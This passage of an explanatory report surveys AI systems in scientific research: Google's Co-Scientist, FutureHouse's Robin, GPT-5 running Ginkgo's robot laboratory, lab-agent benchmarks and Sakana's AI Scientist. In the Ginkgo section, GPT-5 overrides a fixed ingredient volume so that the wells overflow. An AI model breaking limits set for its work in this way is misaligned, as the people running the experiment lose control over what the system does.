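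Suppose a grower asks why the tomato plants in one greenhouse are wilting, and the system proposes four causes: a root fungus, salty water, worms in the roots and cold nights. All four start at 1,200 points, and K is 32.

| Debate | Points moved | Fungus | Salt | Worms | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus beats salt | 16 | 1,216 | 1,184 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Worms beat cold | 16 | 1,216 | 1,184 | 1,216 | 1,184 |
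| Fungus beats worms | 16 | 1,232 | 1,184 | 1,200 | 1,184 |
| Salt beats cold | 16 | 1,232 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,168 |
| Cold beats fungus | 19 | 1,213 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,187 |
| Worms beat salt | 16 | 1,213 | 1,184 | 1,216 | 1,187 |

Before the fifth debate, cold had only a 41 percent chance of beating fungus, so its win moved 19 points from fungus to cold instead of 16. As a result, worms finish three points ahead of fungus, even though fungus won their debate, but a gap that small means nothing after so few debates. The Evolution agent might now combine the two leading hypotheses into a new one, that worms wound the roots and let the fungus in, and enter it in the tournament.

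The ratings show which explanations the judge preferred. The judge is a language model that compares arguments, and nobody has dug up a plant to check them. If the real cause is a leaking can of weedkiller, all four hypotheses are wrong, but one still ranks first. The average rating also stays at 1,200 whether the four are good or bad, because every point one hypothesis gains is lost by another.

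Gottweis and colleagues gave the system 203 research goals and found that its own Elo ratings of its best hypotheses rose the longer it worked. On 15 difficult biomedical problems, it came to rate its hypotheses above those from other models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and above the best guesses of the experts who had set the problems. Later hypotheses build on the winners of earlier debates, so the ratings could have risen partly because the system got better at producing hypotheses that it rates highly.

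Human experts were less impressed. On 11 of the problems, they ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average. The experts also gave it the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions. The laboratory tests are better evidence because their results don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis sounds.

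### Drugs for leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive blood cancer with few good treatments once it returns. Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against it, because doctors already know how safe those drugs are. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five, which the researchers tested on leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) made the cells less viable.

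There was already some evidence for these three drugs. Doctors had tried binimetinib in a clinical trial on heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and it had limited effect. Co-Scientist suggested using it as a first treatment instead. But when the researchers later asked which patients the drug would suit, the system chose frail patients who had already had many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues count this as a success because binimetinib avoids a common interaction with antifungal drugs, but these patients resemble those the drug helped little in the trial.

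The researchers then gave the system a harder task, asking it without expert feedback for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked the top three from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of the leukaemia cell line KG-1a at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in non-cancerous control cells required 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference because a useful drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones.

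The other three leukaemia lines were less encouraging. One required 144 nanomolar, only slightly less than the control cells. The other two required 870 and 1,750, so a dose high enough to stop them would harm the control cells first. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against the most primitive leukaemia cells, but they base this on very few cell lines. The system rated the idea as only moderately novel because other researchers had already explored the same target with different drugs.

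Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one cell line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in another some combinations weakened them.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on what AI results entitle people to claim, concludes only that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates that had support from tests in laboratory cells. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, as Gottweis and colleagues also warn. Another weakness is that the leukaemia tests included no drugs that oncologists had picked without the system, so it is impossible to tell whether three successes out of five is a good result.

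### Liver fibrosis, with a human competitor

Gary Peltz of Stanford University made that kind of comparison in a study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. His laboratory grows organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, from human stem cells and makes them scar by adding the signalling protein TGF-beta. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

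In *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025), Peltz explains that he gave Co-Scientist a single, carefully prepared prompt. He told the system to look at epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, and to plan for tests in his organoids. The system suggested three drug targets. Peltz chose two others from the literature, and his team tested drugs against all five.

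| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three | All three blocked scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One | No benefit, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One | No benefit |

Vorinostat attracted the most interest because US regulators have already approved it as a cancer drug. It prevented 91 percent of the changes that TGF-beta caused in the packaging of the cells' DNA, and it promoted the growth of working liver tissue.

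Two of the system's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, which is a striking result, but the numbers are tiny. If two of the five targets were bound to work and the picks were random, both would be among the system's three 30 percent of the time. Peltz was also the only scientist in the comparison, and another expert might have chosen differently.

Vorinostat was not a completely new idea either. Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, but only two that directly investigated vorinostat. The system had therefore found a neglected lead, which is useful because no one can read the whole literature. EZH2 had similar support from two mouse models but failed in the organoids, so earlier animal results alone would not have identified the right target.

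Peltz's team added the drugs at the same time as TGF-beta, so the experiment tested whether they prevent scarring, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor. The organoids also lack immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Peltz told Dolan that his team was studying whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis.

### Cell ageing

Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg look for genetic changes that return aged, damaged cells to a more youthful state. To help them, Co-Scientist searched tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 genetic factors to test. Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging* reports that laboratory tests validated "a couple" of its hypotheses, but not how many the team tested. The success rate could be about one in ten if they tested all 20 or so, or one in two if they tested only four.

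The two biologists also use Co-Scientist after an experiment. Their laboratory switches thousands of genes on or off and records how the cells respond. Connecting those results with earlier research can take up to six months, but they say it takes a few days with Co-Scientist. This may save more time than the system's original suggestions did, but the account comes from Google and its collaborators and does not include a check of the faster analysis.

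### The Penadés case

The best-known test of Co-Scientist involved a discovery that people had already made. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA found in bacteria that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Cf-PICIs rely on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to move from one bacterium to another. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages can infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs occur in many species of bacteria.

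The team spent years working out why. They found that a cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. The tailless heads leave the cell and attach to tails from phages that infect other species, and these tails let them inject their DNA into those species. In the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, Penadés compares the tails to keys that open the doors of new hosts.

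The team had not yet published this when Google asked them to try Co-Scientist. Testing a new hypothesis can take many years, so they asked it something they already knew, which was how cf-PICIs spread across bacterial species. Two days later, the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that the heads interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

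Critics soon pointed out that much of the answer was already in print. In 2023, Penadés's group had published a paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and Co-Scientist had access to it. The paper did not include the last step, that a cf-PICI can also pick up tails outside the cell, which the researchers learned later. At the time, they believed it could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer simply because it did not take this supposed limit into account.

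Penadés accepts that the pieces had all been published, but says they were scattered and the system put them together. He and his co-authors also put the question to other leading AI models, which did not find the answer, according to their paper on the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Some of the system's other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

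The objection rules out the idea that Co-Scientist worked out the mechanism from almost nothing, as the phrase "minimal background information" in the *Nature* paper might suggest. The result is still not trivial, because human experts had the same papers and a good reason to connect them, and a wrong assumption can mislead a whole field. But if the system ignored the assumption by accident, it might as easily ignore a correct one next time, and one success cannot show how often that happens.

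The contrast between two days and a decade is also misleading, because the decade included the experiments that established the mechanism, while the system only produced a hypothesis. An early suggestion might still have saved the team years, as Google DeepMind argues, but the team would have had five possibilities to consider without knowing that the first was right.

### Robin also analyses the data

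*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, on the same day. Robin comes from the research organisation FutureHouse and runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) describes Robin's main test, a search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might improve, then proposed a drug that nobody had suggested for the disease.

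Robin's agents also analyse laboratory data, which people did in Co-Scientist's leukaemia and liver studies. An agent called Finch analyses the raw data, and Robin uses the results to revise its hypotheses and suggest further experiments. In the macular degeneration project, these follow-up experiments led to possible new drug targets. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts who worked on the same data confirmed Finch's conclusions. That is a stronger check than a second AI agent would provide, but an error in the experiment would mislead both Finch and the analysts.

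Robin analyzes results automatically, so researchers no longer have to interpret each one before it can suggest what to do next. It still cannot carry out its suggestions, so people must do the laboratory work in every round. The treatments it proposed would also need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, argues that this wait is becoming the main obstacle in much of science. The title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances when people make conjectures and try to refute them. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce in large numbers, but refuting them still takes cells, chemicals, instruments and staff, and the cells take as long to grow as they did before. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, since a computer can check many of their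 results.

When Google launched Co-Scientist in May, it described the search for promising ideas as a significant bottleneck. By July its view had shifted slightly, and it said that most scientists have plenty of ideas and need to know which to pursue. The later view fits Google's own projects better, since the leukaemia researchers tested five of the 30 candidates the system gave them.

A system like Co-Scientist eases the problem if it improves the ideas, but makes it worse if it only adds to them. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 tests a year. If one idea in ten is right, it will make about two discoveries a year, however long its list of ideas. If better ranking raises that to one in four, it will make about five with the same staff and equipment. Only Peltz's study directly compared Co-Scientist's success rate in the laboratory with a human expert's, and it involved five targets.

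Bad suggestions also use up experts' time before anyone reaches the laboratory. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leaders, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal, and it may take a specialist to spot it. He wants models to mark which of their claims are uncertain, as AlphaFold does by attaching a confidence score to each part of a predicted protein. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this for open-ended hypotheses. Making a system more cautious is only a partial solution, because it then tends to repeat what is already known.

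Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. They add that it has access to few negative results because scientists seldom publish them. It could therefore recommend an experiment that another laboratory has already tried without success, and extra computation would not reveal the failure.

Google DeepMind wants governments to invest in robotic laboratories and in public research facilities where scientists can rent time to test ideas from AI. The company has set up its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with its agents. It would benefit from the public spending it recommends, since a hypothesis generator is worth more when its users can test its hypotheses. But scientists already struggle to get enough time in public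 research facilities.

### Who did each step

People chose every question and often narrowed it considerably. The leukaemia search began with a list of approved drugs, Peltz specified epigenomic changes, and Penadés's team asked about a mechanism they had already found. Co-Scientist formed and ranked the hypotheses, and in the leukaemia and liver studies experts decided which ones to test.

People also ran the laboratory tests. In the liver study they used some methods the system had recommended, such as measuring gene activity in individual cells. They judged the results too, although Co-Scientist helped interpret data in the ageing project. The scientists who signed the papers are responsible for the published claims, and Google's launch announcement makes users responsible for any decision they base on the system's output.

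This is AI-assisted research, at level 2 on King's scale, like Microsoft's battery project with Yale. The harder leukaemia task was also at level 2, because experts still picked the drugs to test, although they had given the system no feedback. Robin automates more of the cycle but also fits level 2, since people carry out its experiments.

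## GPT-5 in Ginkgo's robot laboratory: an automated cycle of experiments on a fixed problem

People had to run every experiment that Co-Scientist and Robin proposed. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks published a study in which robots ran most of the experiments. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed mixtures of chemicals for making a protein, Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an earlier project in which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a method for cloning DNA 79 times as efficient, but people did the laboratory work.

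### Making proteins without living cells

Drug makers usually produce proteins such as insulin by putting a gene into living cells and growing the cells. Cell-free protein synthesis uses the contents of cells instead. Technicians grow the bacterium *E. coli*, break the cells open and remove the debris. The remaining liquid, called lysate, contains the machinery that cells use to make proteins. The technicians add DNA with the instructions for the protein they want, along with amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), a source of energy, salts and other ingredients. The machinery then assembles the protein.

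Researchers like the method because they can test many proteins without waiting for cells to grow, but the mixture is expensive and hard to improve. Its ingredients affect one another, and adding more of one does not always help. A little phosphate helps production, for example, but a lot stops it almost completely.

The team tested its mixtures on superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), an engineered version of a jellyfish protein. It glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has made by how brightly the mixture glows. Few biological questions can be measured so easily. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that closed loops are hard to build in biomedicine because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. OpenAI and Ginkgo chose a problem with fairly quick tests and numerical results.

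### One turn of the cycle

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with five parts:

1. GPT-5 designs a plastic plate with 384 small wells, each of which holds 20 microlitres, less than a drop. The plate has 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. The other wells hold controls and known amounts of sfGFP.
2. A program checks that the laboratory can run the design. It rejects plates with unavailable ingredients, impossible volumes or missing controls.
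3. Ginkgo's software turns the design into instructions for robots, which add the ingredients and carry the plate from one instrument to the next.
4. The plate usually sits at 30°C for 20 hours. An instrument then measures the glow, and software converts it into grams of protein per litre.
5. GPT-5 receives the results, writes notes on what seemed to work and designs more plates.

GPT-5's part of each cycle took about an hour, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

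The checking program rejected enough designs that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Of the 480 plates that passed and went to the robots, only two had basic flaws. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of an ingredient to make room for others, so the wells held too much liquid. Scientific American reports a recipe with a negative amount of water, which is probably the same incident. On the other plate, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well received only two sugars and produced no protein. Two flawed plates in 480 is a good record for GPT-5 and the checking program together, but it does not show how often GPT-5 alone made mistakes. The program also could not assess whether a valid design was a good idea.

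### Six rounds and a new record

Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University held the earlier record, with a recipe it released in August 2025. The best mixture from GPT-5 and Ginkgo beat that recipe on cost and yield.

| Measure | Stanford recipe | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 | 40% lower |
| Cost per gram without lysate and DNA | $60 | $26 | 57% lower |
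| Protein per litre of mixture | 2.39 g | 3.04 g | 27% higher |

Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". The dollar figures cover only the contents of the mixture, so they cannot be compared with the price of a commercial kit.

The project took six months and six rounds, which the paper numbers from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
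| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without examples or data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | The team began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, a computer, fuller data and the Stanford paper; the team improved the lysate and changed the DNA |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The team chose among designs with a checklist written by experts |

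These rounds total 480 plates and about 28,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole project. Neither account explains what the other hundred plates were for.

Costs fell in every round, but the Stanford record stood until round 4, when many mixtures beat Stanford's cost per gram in the same kind of plate. The 40 percent figure comes from rounds 4 to 6, which took two months, and was measured in 2-millilitre tubes that Ginkgo's staff filled by hand. The team retested its best recipes in these tubes because Stanford had used them and the mixtures make far more protein when they get more oxygen. In the robots' small wells, the cheapest recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for Stanford's. Another new recipe may be more useful for a robotic laboratory. It cost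 slightly more, at $430 per gram, but averaged 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, although its results varied widely from copy to copy.

The comparison uses Stanford's published figures, not results from running the Stanford recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better lysate rather than a better recipe.

### What people did

According to the paper, human intervention was "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That describes the work within each round fairly well, but not the changes between rounds.

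In round 1, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, which GPT-5's notes described as a problem. Ginkgo's staff manually identified the liquids the robots were dispensing badly, then diluted some and changed the chemistry of others. The typical variation between copies fell to 17 percent. GPT-5's notes also included requests for so many new ingredients that the team had it rank them, then bought the ones that were for sale. After round 3, people switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the lysate preparation. They also wrote all the robots' protocols and decided when to give GPT-5 the Stanford paper.

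People also did considerable routine work. The paper credits eight people with loading and unloading the robots and doing the manual experiments, eight with preparing lysate and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of reagents and protocol improvements among the study's limitations.

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares the laboratory to Waymo's self-driving taxis, in which the passenger sets the destination and the AI drives. The comparison fits in that people set the goal, choosing the protein, the measure of success and most of the available ingredients. It fits less well in that people also replaced a major part of the system partway through the experiments.

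### How much came from GPT-5

GPT-5's suggestions clearly drew on some useful biochemistry. Its first mixtures made protein although it had no data to work from, which surprised Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI. Before it had access to the Stanford paper, it also suggested several of the ingredients that had lowered Stanford's costs. For example, it proposed replacing expensive nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, with cheaper precursors that the lysate could convert.

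It is much harder to say how much of the 40 percent GPT-5 was responsible for. The big improvement in round 4 followed several changes made at once, including better lysate, new DNA, more data, internet access and a paper containing the best existing recipe. Smith and colleagues did not test these changes separately. The winning recipes also share much of their chemistry with Stanford's, although the amounts differ and some ingredients are new.

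Judging by the cost figures, people also contributed to the saving. A litre of the Stanford mixture costs $1,676, and the paper's numbers imply that a litre of the cheapest new one costs about $1,280. Only about $65 of the roughly $390 saved came from the ingredients that GPT-5 varied. The rest came from lysate and DNA, which make up over 90 percent of the cost of Stanford's mixture. Ginkgo's standard protocol set the amounts of both, using a sixth less lysate and about 40 percent less DNA than Stanford did. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for this part of the saving, because a mixture with less lysate and DNA should make less protein, yet GPT-5's recipes made more. But the better lysate probably helped as well, and the calculation assumes that it costs the same as Stanford's.

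The number of experiments must have mattered too. Researchers had used machine learning to improve cell-free mixtures for years before GPT-5, usually with simpler statistical models like the original Eve's. The obvious control would be to give such a model the same ingredients and number of plates. Smith and colleagues report no such test, so the study doesn't establish whether a language model was better than a simpler method. They believe work on this scale would have been impossible without an AI-driven laboratory, but robots could also have run plates that a conventional program designed.

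How the team picked among GPT-5's designs didn't seem to matter much either. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored them. In rounds 4 and 5, the team dropped the scores and chose at random among the valid designs, and costs kept falling. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores.

GPT-5 also proposed explanations for the results. It noticed, for instance, that mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap compound that stabilises DNA and RNA, made about twice as much protein in round 6 as those without it. Spermidine may have caused the difference, but the mixtures containing it could also have differed in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need more experiments.

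### Other proteins

Nobody needs large amounts of cheap sfGFP, so the recipes are valuable mainly if they work for other proteins. The team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The team did not try Stanford's recipe on the same proteins, so there is no evidence yet that the new recipe makes them more cheaply. It is also unclear whether the new recipe would work with lysate from other organisms.

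This limits the discovery more than the method, because a laboratory could repeat the cycle for each new protein. It would need a quick way to measure the protein, which is easy for one that glows and harder for most medicines. Ginkgo now sells the improved mixture, so customers will find out how widely it works. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the study.

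### Google DeepMind's laboratory and the new Eve

Google DeepMind wants to apply a similar cycle to materials. In December 2025, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, announced that the company would establish its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. The laboratory would be built around the Gemini models, and its robots would make and examine hundreds of materials a day, overseen by a team of researchers. One target is a superconductor that works at ordinary temperature and pressure. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the laboratory has opened.

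The company has started on physical chemistry without waiting for the building. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the two companies "near-autonomously" invented and confirmed a new chemical process in 31 days. As in the Ginkgo study, how close the work was to autonomous depends on what people did during that time.

At Chalmers, Ross King's team has rebuilt the robot scientist Eve with large language models and automated reasoning. Wik (2026) explains in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers gave Eve knowledge of yeast's genes and metabolism, along with earlier studies. Eve then identified promising questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and updated its knowledge.

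GPT-5 worked on one question at Ginkgo for six months, how to make sfGFP more cheaply, while Eve looks for gaps in what biologists know about yeast and picks one to investigate. Choosing its own question is part of King's definition of level 4, although people still chose the organism and supplied the background knowledge. King says that people remain essential for setting research priorities, judging the wider importance of results and overseeing ethics. Eve's questions may also be less valuable than they sound, because gaps in knowledge about yeast are easy to find and only some of them matter.

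### How robotic laboratories fail

Some failures are mechanical. A-Lab, the materials laboratory at Berkeley, mixes powders, bakes them in ovens and identifies the products with X-rays, and software uses the results to choose the next recipe. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that A-Lab's robots stop when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student gets a message in the middle of the night and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that a robot could press its start button.

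A wrong conclusion from machines that run perfectly is worse than a jam, because a jam is easy to notice. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab had produced dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new, and the journal later published a correction. A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so it can also produce mistaken results faster than people can check them.

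In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduced a project that had met a similar problem. Its agents design molecules that stick to a chosen protein, test them with robots and use the results to improve the designs. In one search, the system appeared to have found a better molecule for the protein myoglobin, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. The reporter 张 (2026) adds in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the software keeps a virtual copy of the workbench to catch collisions and empty pipettes before the robot moves. This copy prevents accidents but could not have exposed the false discovery.

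A third kind of failure happens when an instrument drifts without breaking. Thirteen laboratories tested how AI models handle this in AI Scientists' Last Exam, a set of tasks on real robots. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports the results for seven models and 4,079 physical experiments. In 20 runs, the organisers secretly made the robot dispense the wrong volumes, and the models got back to their target in 12 of them. One Claude model repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something was wrong with the system, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed a similar mismatch but dismissed it as noise.

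The exam also shows how much harder real experiments are than simulated ones. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 when it optimised mixtures in a simulation and 16 on real equipment. In the hardest mixing task, which had eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs met the target. Most of these tasks allowed only 12 attempts, so the results are not directly comparable with Ginkgo's, but they suggest that GPT-5 benefited from having thousands of attempts. Ginkgo's staff also found and fixed the dispensing errors.

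### What agents still misread

In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a test of whether AI agents can interpret the raw results of everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that this work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which are rarer in the polished charts of scientific papers. OpenAI and the enzyme company Ligo developed the 100 tasks from real experiments. The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and gels, which sort pieces of DNA by size into visible bands.

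GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, earned 66.7 percent of the available points, up from 43.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its remaining mistakes are basic. When asked to choose a bacterial colony from a gel, it told two patterns of bands apart but mixed up which was which, so it picked the wrong colony. When it counted colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was 12 percent too high. A technician might occasionally make the same mistakes, but in a closed loop the next experiment may start before anyone checks the plate again. OpenAI warns that the higher score does not make the model's judgment reliable in a laboratory.

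GPT-5 avoided most of these difficulties at Ginkgo because it received numbers instead of images. Many biologists would have to give an agent much messier results.

Agents are also weak at choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics projects and asked agents what the laboratory should do next. The agents understood earlier experiments well, but the best, GPT-6 Astra, met only 41 percent of the criteria for a good decision. One-sentence hints helped, so the agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. The benchmark treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, so it can somewhat underrate an agent that proposes a good alternative.

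Physics has a similar gap. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), agents operated virtual instruments that replayed data from real experiments. They met 70 to 83 percent of the criteria for taking measurements, but only 28 to 46 percent of those for analysing them. Together, these tests suggest that agents can run many routine experiments but are less reliable at interpreting the results.

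### The five steps at Ginkgo

People chose the question, the protein and the measure of success. GPT-5 formed the hypotheses, since each mixture was a guess about what would make protein more cheaply. Robots ran nearly all the tests, while people prepared the materials and filled the tubes for the final comparison. GPT-5 interpreted the results of each round, but people checked its main conclusions and established the record. The authors and their companies are responsible for the published claims.

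*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that the AI systems that reason most independently still rely on people for physical experiments, while those that complete the whole cycle without people work only on computers. Ginkgo's laboratory went further than either kind by connecting a general language model to robots, on a problem that suited both the model and the robots.

Within each round, the system ran the loop on a fixed question with a fixed list of ingredients, which is level 3 on King's scale. Between rounds it was closer to level 2, because people made important contributions, including a better lysate and the Stanford recipe. Adam needed no such help while its loop was running, but GPT-5 was far more flexible and could suggest ingredients that nobody had put on its list.

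## The AI Scientist: a research paper produced from idea to manuscript

At Ginkgo, people chose the problem, and GPT-5 and the robots automated the middle stages of the study. The AI Scientist is the best-known attempt to automate every stage of research, from idea to finished paper. It works only on machine learning, where a computer can run every experiment.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up far smaller than Google or Microsoft, led the development of the AI Scientist, working with researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. Two of those researchers, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, now also work at Recursive, the self-improvement start-up backed by Alphabet's venture fund. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) chose to test the AI Scientist because no other system came with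 such bold promises or had attracted so much attention. Surveys and critiques of automated research have used it as a reference point ever since.

### Two ways to produce a paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions of the system. The older one needs a template, which is a short working program that trains a small model on standard data. From there it works in six steps:

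1. It reads the template and one or two example ideas, then proposes new ideas. Each has a plan for experiments and the system's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that closely resemble existing work.
3. It plans up to five experiments. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template to run them and has up to four attempts to repair code that crashes.
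4. It takes notes on the results and writes code to draw the figures.
5. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section, searching the literature again for work to cite.
6. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Beel and his co-authors had assumed that a prompt would be enough, but an undergraduate on their team spent 15 hours preparing the code for the template.

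The newer version starts from a broad theme and writes its own code. It tries several versions of an experiment at once, and each can branch into further versions. A language model selects which branches to develop, and another checks the figures for problems such as missing labels. The search has four stages: getting a basic experiment to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and changing one part at a time to see which parts matter. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best branch as the starting point for the next.

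In one run, the AI Scientist investigated why image models take shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. It built a set of coloured digits and tested whether slowing part of the learning would help. In later branches, it fixed a crash, balanced the colours and added photographs of faces and birds. A whole run takes from a few hours to more than 15 hours.

### The workshop test

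In 2025, the team submitted three papers generated by the tree-search version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, is about ideas that failed in instructive ways. The organisers agreed to the test, and UBC's ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated paper. The researchers did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work.

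The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 percent. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical papers would be accepted. The AI Scientist had one of three accepted, which is a little worse, although three typical papers would do no better about a fifth of the time. The team judged that none of its papers was good enough for the main conference.

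Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls this the first fully AI-authored paper to clear formal academic scrutiny. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, mention that a paper from another system, Zochi, was accepted to the main ACL conference, which is harder to get into than a workshop. But that paper was not fully AI-authored, because people had steered Zochi's experiments and made the figures.

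The successful paper was about an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The AI Scientist proposed penalising large differences between the network's representations of neighbouring items, to help the network handle arithmetic expressions it had not seen. The penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse, but this negative result suited the workshop well.

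The researchers examined the code and found that about 57 percent of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the accuracy figures unreliable. The paper was also unclear about which representations the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave it a 7 described the wrong ones. Peer review is a weak check on such errors because reviewers mostly read the paper, not the code.

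Nobody edited the three papers, but people chose them from a much larger output.

| Subject of the paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for large jumps | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Errors in training labels | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

At each stage the researchers kept the most promising work, checking that ideas fitted the workshop, that the code tested them properly and that the drafts had no obvious faults. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this selection. However, someone would still have had to find them among dozens of others.

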